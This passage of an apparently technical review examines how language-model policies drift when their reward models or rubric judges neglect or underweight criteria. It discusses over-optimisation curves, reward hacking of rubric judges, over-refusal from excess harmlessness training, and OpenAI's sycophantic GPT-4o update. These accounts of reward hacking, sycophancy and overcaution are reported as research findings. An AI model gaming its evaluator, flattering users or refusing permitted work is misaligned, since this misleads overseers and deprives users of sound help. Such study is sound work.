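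Training on these pairs in sequence left the harmless rate above 97% but the helpful win rate between 34% and 46%, below the starting model's 50%. Helpfulness came last in this sequence, so the last criterion does not always have the most influence. Mixing the pairs instead gave a helpful win rate of 53% or 54%, with a harmless rate above 99%. Whether joint training works better than sequential training therefore seems to depend on the data.

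Adding a third criterion can cause further losses. *OrthAlign* also reports results for a version of Mistral-7B trained with plain DPO on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. Its harmless rate was 20.2% at the start, 51.0% after the second stage and 27.1% after the third. Its helpful win rate fell only from 74.2% to 72.9% in the third stage. With OrthAlign's restriction on the updates, the harmless rate fell only from 80.6% to 78.0% in that stage.

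All these figures are for policies, and neither paper tests DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs in its order comparison. A reward model trained on the same criteria in the same order might retain more or less of the first criterion than the policies did.

### Successive rounds of training

Developers often repeat the RLHF cycle. Each time, they collect preferences between the latest policy's answers, then retrain the reward model and the policy. The fresh data should keep the reward model accurate on the kind of text the policy now writes.

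The new data can also leave out a criterion accidentally. If the first round teaches the policy to be polite, nearly all its answers will be polite, so the new pairs will rarely differ on politeness. Like the two-input scorer trained on matched pairs, a reward model that continues from its old weights should keep its preference for politeness. One that starts afresh and is trained only on the new pairs has almost nothing to learn that preference from, so it may be insensitive to politeness. The policy could then become rude again without losing reward. Including old pairs in the training data would guard against this.

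In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways of handling preference pairs from earlier rounds: training each reward model on the latest round's pairs only, on the pairs from every round combined, or on a sample from every round that keeps the total constant. They ran four rounds, each adding preferences on 1,000 prompts, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million. A much larger reward model, the "gold model", provided the preferences in place of human annotators and also scored the results.

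Using the latest pairs, sampling from every round, and combining all the pairs each did better than stopping after one round. Policies that moved far from the starting model had gold scores below zero after one round, but their scores stayed positive after four. Combining all the pairs worked best, most clearly for policies at a moderate distance from the starting model. Sampling from every round was only slightly better than using the latest pairs.

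By the fourth round, the combined dataset is about four times the size of the other two, and Wolf and colleagues note that more data is known to reduce this kind of failure. Comparing the sampled dataset with the latest one is more useful, because they are the same size but only the sampled one includes old pairs. Including them brought only a small benefit, so most of the advantage of keeping everything may come from having more data rather than from retaining what the model learned in earlier rounds.

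The study can't show whether training on old pairs preserves sensitivity to a neglected criterion. A single gold model supplied every label, so the researchers did not measure separate criteria. Every reward model also started from the same base, so a model trained only on the latest pairs had never seen the old ones and could not, strictly speaking, forget them.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or used the lowest score. With the small reward models, averaging scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both came close to the results from combining all the data. Using the lowest score could be especially helpful for a neglected criterion, because an answer would need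 a high score from every earlier model, including any still sensitive to that criterion.

The policy's starting point also mattered. Resetting the policy to the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the better reward models of later rounds did not undo the damage from the early ones, and the policy's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

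### Which model forgot?

When a model's answers get worse on a criterion after a new training stage, either the evaluator or the policy may have forgotten something. The evaluator has forgotten if it ranks old pairs less accurately than before. The policy can forget even if the evaluator hasn't. For example, if the new stage has no prompts or rewards that involve politeness, the reward doesn't keep the policy polite, and a KL penalty may be too weak to do so.

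Developers can check whether the evaluator or the policy has forgotten earlier training by running each new evaluator on a fixed set of old preference pairs, and by having people or an independent evaluator grade each new policy's answers to a fixed set of old prompts. If the evaluator has forgotten, they can retrain it on its old preference data. Retraining the policy requires the old prompts and rewards, or good examples of its earlier answers.

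Meta seems to have run into the second problem while developing Llama 2. In some rounds it had the policy write several answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned the policy on those. At first it used only answers from the latest version of the policy, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures. Since old answers were enough to repair the policy, the reward model need not have stopped favouring rhyme.

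Developers of more recent models have run into the same difficulty with reinforcement learning. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model with 688 billion parameters, reports that training one capability at a time often led the policy to exploit that capability's reward and get worse at behaviour that the stage did not cover. This first-hand account directly supports the policy link, but the report gives no measurements of the losses, so readers can't tell how big they were or which capabilities suffered.

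To remedy this, the company trained several capabilities in every stage. Each stage covered instruction following, human preferences and the use of software tools. Order still played a part, since safety was added only in later stages. The developers normalised each reward separately before combining them. Between stages, they tested the model to find its weakest behaviours, created new data to address them and changed the training mixture.

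SK Telecom used simple rules to check requirements such as length limits and formats, and a judge with a rubric to grade general answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. A length rule is fixed, so it can't lose sensitivity, and the judge's grades can't preserve the quality of general answers during a stage that has no general tasks. The losses that the company describes could therefore have happened without any change in the evaluators. Its final recipe also has no KL penalty, so if the earlier trials had none either, nothing in the objective kept the policy near its starting point.

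The Shanghai AI Laboratory also left safety to a later stage when training its reasoning model SafeWork-R1, and trained it jointly with other abilities. This fits the order comparisons, in which the criterion trained last usually did best and a stage spent on one criterion tended to damage the other. But A.X K2 had already been trained on safety examples during supervised fine-tuning, so the late safety stage of its reinforcement learning was not its first training on safety.

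## Why would a policy drift where its evaluator cannot see?

If higher-scoring answers tend to be worse on a quality that the evaluator overlooks, the policy gets worse on that quality. If the score and the quality are unrelated, the simplest theory predicts no harm, because raising the score pushes the quality neither up nor down. The theory takes the evaluator's gap as given, so it covers only the policy link and the quality link.

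### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual training objective, the average score minus a KL penalty with weight β, has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the best policy gives answer y the probability

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the score, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective on that prompt works out to β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*.

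With β at 0.5, if one answer scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two answers have the same score, their relative odds don't change. An answer that the starting model would never write still has zero probability, however high its score.

Reinforcement learning only approximates this policy. Some developers train without a KL penalty, as SK Telecom did in its final recipe. The length of training then roughly takes the place of β.

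### Two qualities that trade off

Suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt vary on two qualities, a and b. Each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.3, so answers that are better on a tend to be slightly worse on b. If the score is a weighted sum of a and b, the reweighting moves the centre of the distribution without changing its shape. The average of each quality moves by its covariance with the score, divided by β.

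An evaluator that scores only *a* has a covariance of 1 with *a* and −0.3 with *b*. With β at 0.5, the averages of *a* and *b* become 2.0 and −0.6. The table shows other evaluators, and its last column repeats the calculation with no correlation between *a* and *b*.

| Evaluator | Score | Average a | Average b | Average b with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to b | a | 2.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
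| Small weight on b | a + 0.1b | 1.94 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Enough weight to hold b steady | a + 0.3b | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Large weight on b | a + 0.8b | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Inverted on b | a − 0.3b | 2.18 | −1.20 | −0.60 |

A blind evaluator lowers b here only because a and b trade off. When they are uncorrelated, b stays where it was, and with a positive correlation it would improve. An inverted evaluator lowers b even when a and b are uncorrelated, and when they trade off, it lowers b twice as far as the blind evaluator does. The inverted evaluator also moves the policy a little further from the starting model, but at equal KL divergence b would still fall to about −1.06.

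In the second row, b still has some weight but is outweighed, so the evaluator ranks every matched pair correctly on b, yet the policy still gets worse on b. Preventing this requires a weight on b of at least 0.3, and a test on matched pairs can't show whether the weight is that high.

The policy can improve overall even when b falls. If the developers value a and b equally, the blind evaluator produces a net gain of 1.4. They lose overall only if a unit of b is worth more than 3.3 units of a. With the inverted evaluator, that threshold drops to 1.8.

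In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this rule without assuming bell curves. When the KL penalty is strong, any measurable behaviour changes by approximately its covariance with the score, divided by β. They apply the rule to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, and report that the difference in score between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user predicts the direction of the drift.

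Developers could apply the same rule before training by sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting model, scoring them with the evaluator, grading them separately on the neglected criterion, and checking whether the scores and grades are correlated. They would have to compare answers to the same prompt, because a policy can't choose its prompts. Across a whole dataset, accuracy and concision may look compatible only because easy prompts get answers that are both accurate and concise.

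The rule also explains why some gaps do little damage. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows it. If the gap in scores is the same and the penalty is strong, a behaviour that begins at 1% changes about 25 times less than one that begins at 50%. A large rise in the score may also leave the neglected quality unchanged. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's training score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero, which is roughly what the zero-correlation case would predict.

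### Agents paid for only some of their work

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure.

In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost, and the employer can pay only for what it can measure. When the tasks draw on the same limited attention, a bonus for one takes effort away from the others. If an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. Without a bonus, the agent still does some work and is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

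Leaving aside the agent's dislike of risk, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the employer's benefit from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and the bonus should be smaller. When it is negative, they are complements, and the bonus should be larger because it encourages effort on both.

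The KL penalty in the Gaussian example has the same form as this cost of effort. Raising a and b together incurs a large penalty because the starting model rarely writes answers that are good on both, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.3. If a is worth 1 and b is worth v, the best reward for a is 1 − 0.3v, which reaches zero when v is 3.3, the same threshold as before. Above that threshold, developers who can score only a would do better to leave the starting model as it is.

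The premise that tasks compete for effort is the one most likely to fail for language models. A policy doesn't get tired, and an accurate answer can be as polite as an inaccurate one. Some qualities do compete, such as completeness and brevity, and a limit on reasoning time could force a choice between checking facts and planning the answer. Whether two criteria compete therefore needs to be measured for each pair.

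Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI systems. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. But their proof assumes that the agent has a fixed budget of effort and that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. This rules out complements, where work on one quality improves another. "Too little" also means less than the ideal allocation, so a policy could improve on an unscored quality during training and still put too little effort into it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the quality will decline.

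### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) derive a more drastic result from stronger assumptions. People care about several attributes of the world, and raising any of them uses limited resources. An AI system's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the system keeps optimising until it can't raise the objective any further. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

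"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement gets 7.1 on each and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first and then falls. The paper also proves that the loss has no limit if extreme changes in any direction are eventually either impossible or undesirable, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

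Two of these premises are doubtful for language models. Developers rarely optimise to the limit, because they use a KL penalty or stop early. And a starting model is seldom so good that it can improve on one quality only by getting worse on another, so early in training a policy may be able to improve on several criteria at once. The competition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe should become more important later, as the easy improvements run out.

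They also identify two safer cases. If the system holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable objective is a real gain. In the Gaussian example, holding b constant requires a weight of 0.3 on b, which reduces the gain in a from 2.0 to 1.82. Small changes from the starting point are also safe if the objective covers the attributes that matter most there and the system wastes no resources. A KL penalty keeps changes small, but it restrains harmless rewording as well as changes in the omitted attributes.

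Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an imperfect objective, or proxy, is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

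The first proxy is safe only because the robot can't act at random. If it could, the proxy would give 0.5 to a robot that cleans the attic half the time and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen, though their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives values all policies equally. This remains true when only near-optimal policies are considered.

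Language models sample their words, so the theorem covers them, at least when their answers have a maximum length. Its practical relevance depends on the premise that every possible pair of policies matters. Training follows one path from one starting model and never reaches most of the policies that the proxy misjudges. In the Gaussian example with a and b uncorrelated, the blind evaluator is hackable because it would give a higher score to a policy with slightly higher a and disastrous b, but optimising its score leaves b unchanged. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

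They also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the choice is among a finite set of policies, such as a dozen saved checkpoints. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that excludes sets of policies whose behaviour varies along only a single line. The corrected theorem still doesn't establish that a particular reward model is one of these proxies.

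*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and counts a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy makes its true reward lower than the base policy's. This can't happen in the Gaussian example under a KL penalty, because the true reward changes by its covariance with the proxy divided by β, so a positive correlation guarantees an improvement. The true reward can rise and then fall only if this linear relationship fails to hold.

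### Drift and the search for errors

In the Gaussian example, the evaluator measures a perfectly, and b declines only because ordinary answers that are good on a tend to be worse on b. This is passive drift. Mistakes in the evaluator can also cause drift. Training can lead the policy to unusual answers that the evaluator scores far too highly, even on the criterion it was trained to judge. The policy only has to produce such an answer occasionally for training to make it more common. It doesn't have to understand the evaluator or intend to deceive it.

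Suppose half of the starting model's answers are good and score 1. The other half are bad and nearly all score 0, but one in fifty of them scores 4 by mistake. Those mistakes make up 1% of all answers. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

| β | Average score | Good answers | Bad answers with a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.54 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 59% | 5% |
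| 1 | 1.48 | 57% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 11% | 88% |

On random pairs of one good and one bad answer, this evaluator is right 98% of the time. It improves the policy under weak optimisation, but as optimisation gets stronger, its mistakes dominate while the average score keeps rising. Shapira and colleagues likewise point out that a few rare answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger.

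Stronger optimisation makes both problems worse, but at different rates. Drift grows in proportion to 1/β, so halving β in the Gaussian example doubles the fall in b from 0.6 to 1.2. The advantage of an overscored answer grows exponentially with 1/β. If an answer is scored three points too high, its probability relative to a correctly scored answer rises by a factor of about 20 when β is 1 and about 400 when β is 0.5.

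Drift and rare, high-scoring mistakes need different remedies. A developer can measure drift in a modest sample of ordinary answers and correct it by giving the neglected criterion more weight. But a sample of 100 answers may contain no rare mistakes, and if the developer finds and penalises one, the next-highest-scoring mistake can take its place.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, stood in for human annotators, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

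They used two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and k₁ and k₂ are constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (k₁ − k₂ d)

reinforcement learning: d × (k₁ − k₂ log d)

In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. Under the first formula, the gain is back to zero when d reaches twice its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula to runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

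Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not reach its peak noticeably sooner. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though this finding could depend on the training settings.

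Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. If the noise is independent of quality, follows a bell curve and varies as much as quality does, half of any rise in the score reflects better quality, and the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, and a reward model that learned this will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But their gold standard was itself a single score, so their curves don't separate the effect of a neglected criterion from that of other errors in the evaluator.

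These experiments used GPT-3 models. Later research found a similar decline at higher KL divergences with DPO and related methods, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues also calculated that regularly replacing the reward model during training should raise the final gold score, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later found such an improvement in their four-round experiments.

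Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

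They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold scores, but log M alone explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed starting model, so they do not yet show that the same law holds when developers train a policy.

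The theory treats quality as a single number. If it also holds for each criterion separately, how much optimisation can improve a neglected criterion depends on how many comparisons provide information about it. If none do, optimisation cannot improve that criterion unless it happens to improve along with something the evaluator does measure.

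## What happened when policies were trained against incomplete evaluators?

Policies trained against incomplete evaluators often got worse on the qualities that the evaluators missed or undervalued. In most of these studies, though, the evaluator's gap didn't come from training it on one criterion at a time. An evaluator can neglect a criterion because later training made it forget, because it never trained on that criterion, because its instructions don't mention it, or because other criteria outweigh it. Only the first two causes result from single-criterion training, so only those cases can directly support the claim that such training harms policies. The other cases show how policies respond to such gaps.

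### Forgotten: policies from narrowed reward models

For language models, Wu and colleagues come closest to following the whole process, from narrowing a reward model to the behavior of a policy trained with it. They trained policies with reward models that had been trained jointly and then narrowed to one criterion each, and measured how often the policies wrote harmful text.

Every policy was also fine-tuned on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, to imitate a developer adapting a model to a new use. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, meaning the share of answers rated 5, was about 12% before the reward model was narrowed. Narrowing raised it by an average of 1.7 percentage points for Anthropic's data, 1.4 for UltraFeedback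 and 0.4 for Hummer, the dataset designed to have less conflict between its criteria.

These differences are small enough to be noise. If two policies both wrote harmful answers 12% of the time, and each answered 1,000 separate test prompts, their measured rates would differ by up to about 3 points in 95 of 100 such comparisons. Wu and colleagues report no error bars, repeat runs or number of test prompts. All four UltraFeedback policies did get worse, by 1.2 to 1.6 points, but they share one baseline, and if its measured rate was low by chance, all four would look worse.

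The changes in the policies also only partly match the changes in their reward models. Further training on empathy made the Hummer reward model much more likely to prefer a safe reply to a harmful one, and the resulting policy was the only Hummer or UltraFeedback policy to become less harmful, by 0.6 points. Training on tone also strengthened the reward model's preference for safe replies, by about 3 points, yet the resulting policy became 1.2 points more harmful, the largest increase of any Hummer policy. Among the UltraFeedback policies, harmfulness rose most after training on honesty, which had hardly changed the reward model's preference for safe replies.

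Even a reliable rise in harmfulness would be hard to attribute to forgetting. Only Anthropic's data include harmlessness as a criterion, so the other reward models had no harmlessness training to forget. Before the narrowing, none of the reward models had much of a preference for safe replies. The experiment also measured only harmfulness, so it would have missed a policy that became vague or inaccurate.

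The remaining result, 1.7 points for Anthropic's data, is an average of two policies, one of which had a reward model that was trained further on harmlessness itself. The result is in the direction we would expect if forgetting were harmful, but it is too small and uncertain to establish that forgetting in an evaluator harms a policy.

### Never trained: policies rewarded only for helpfulness

Bai and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence about narrow training, though not about forgetting. They trained some policies for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness-only policies were "far easier to red-team", meaning easier to provoke into harmful replies. They also found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance on harmlessness, so the policies' weakness matched that of the reward models.

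This supports the claim about single-criterion training, with two reservations. The comparison is between two kinds of trained policy, so it shows that rewarding helpfulness alone gave less protection than rewarding both criteria, but not that it made the policy more harmful than the model it started from. The policies trained for both criteria were probably also trained on hostile prompts that the others never received, in which case the evaluators' scores explain only part of the difference.

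### Never specified: qualities missing from a rubric

When a judge works from a rubric, a criterion can go missing before any training begins. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the policy's reward was

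reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of the criteria

If such a policy earns more reward but writes worse answers, the judge may be marking criteria as met when they aren't, or it may be correctly applying a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a separate comparison for each explanation.

To find the judge's errors, the researchers kept the answers and rubrics the same and changed the judge. They compared the training judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in the training. Some policies trained against GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Others trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training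 judge were rejected by all three panel members.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It rose similarly in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to very small models. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The trend in the share of rejected credits is more informative than its level. The share would be above zero even if the policy exploited nothing, because newly credited criteria always include some that the judge credited by chance. GPT-OSS-120B also did about as well as the panel members in a separate test against human experts, so some of the rejected credits may reflect disagreement between competent judges.

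Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of these mistakes, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement. In another third, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim.

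The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. According to the paper's table, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

To find what the rubric omitted, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models judge answers with and without it. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the original model on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. Because the judges were the same both times, weak judges can't be the whole explanation.

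The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column of the table gives the change when the policy answered HealthBench questions instead.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
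| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The make-up of the rubrics probably explains much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or a safety disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of content-rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations from single training runs, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a different balance of criteria would have prevented the decline.

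The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret than the fall in conciseness. The rating scale counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a long answer can lose points even if its claims are as reliable as before. The researchers' own analysis fits this reading. As the policy met more of the content criteria on a given question, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The judges had no question-specific rubrics in this comparison, but their written instructions still favoured brevity, ranking a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one.

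The rubrics therefore left conciseness and relevance mostly unspecified. Factual correctness carried 3.6% of the rubric weight, so it is closer to an outweighed criterion than a missing one. Judge error also made the results worse. When GPT-5.4 was the only judge used for comparison, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 points after training against GPT-OSS-120B.

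The study is good evidence that policies exploit incomplete scores and that their answers get worse, but it doesn't test whether narrow training makes an evaluator lose an ability. The panel could recognise a bloated answer as soon as its instructions allowed for that.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. Because the measure is based on the rubric, it can't warn developers about a quality that the rubric omits.

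### Outweighed: easy criteria that make up for a hard one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a different explanation for the same reversal. Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so a policy that misses the most important criterion can make up the points on easier ones. For example, recognising that a patient needs emergency care may be one of thirty criteria and may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water.

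The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways on HealthBench. Coverage measures how well answers meet the detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

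The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recorded both the gain and the loss on the same policy, so judge error can't explain the split. Two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. But the training judge's errors did contribute. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the policy's answer when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from about a quarter before training.

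The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives averages over three runs for each trained policy.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
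| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and slightly raised coverage. This is strong evidence that outweighing caused part of the decline. The single score for the whole list is a less clean test, because a judge that scores a whole answer can also penalize faults that aren't on the list. Both policies remained far below the original model. Omitted criteria and trade-offs between groups may each explain some of the remaining decline, since the credits for separate groups are still added together.

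The policy with the lower limit wrote answers 42% shorter but was hardly more appropriate, so length alone didn't cause the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the subject matter wasn't the cause either. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again with the weighted sum. Naming one more relevant item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about as much. A policy could therefore drop its most important recommendation, name one extra item and score much higher.

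The effect varied by subject. The same kind of training lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but raised it by 16 in creative and other writing. In science, the two judges without a rubric also disagreed almost completely, with one preferring the original model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The results for medicine may therefore not apply to every use of rubrics. The covariance rule in the last section would suggest the same, since under it, scores on a criterion with a small weight fall only where that criterion conflicts with something that adds more to the reward.

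As in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the effect here only resembles the one claimed for single-criterion training. The important criteria were present and the judge could assess them, but the policy neglected them because missing them lowered the reward only slightly.

### Outweighed in practice: too much caution and too much flattery

Developers have seen one criterion outweigh another in their own assistants. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. The policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which made them much less useful.

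Bai and colleagues attribute the policy's refusals to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. Harmlessness improved faster because a flat refusal was easy to learn and already scored well.

Harmlessness had outweighed helpfulness in the policy's training, and Anthropic partly corrected this by including more helpfulness prompts. Because the extra prompts helped, the reward model must still have given useful credit for helpfulness, and nothing suggests that it had lost sensitivity to either criterion. A second cause was the lack of good replies in Anthropic's harmlessness data, which is a case of missing training.

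OpenAI described a case with the opposite symptom. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model further towards sycophancy.

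If this account is right, the main signal still distinguished flattery from good advice but no longer had enough weight to prevent sycophancy. A developer can cause this by adding another source of reward that favours the unwanted behaviour, even if no evaluator becomes less able to detect it. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each signal contributed, so the explanation is the company's judgement. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

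### Judges that a policy learned to fool

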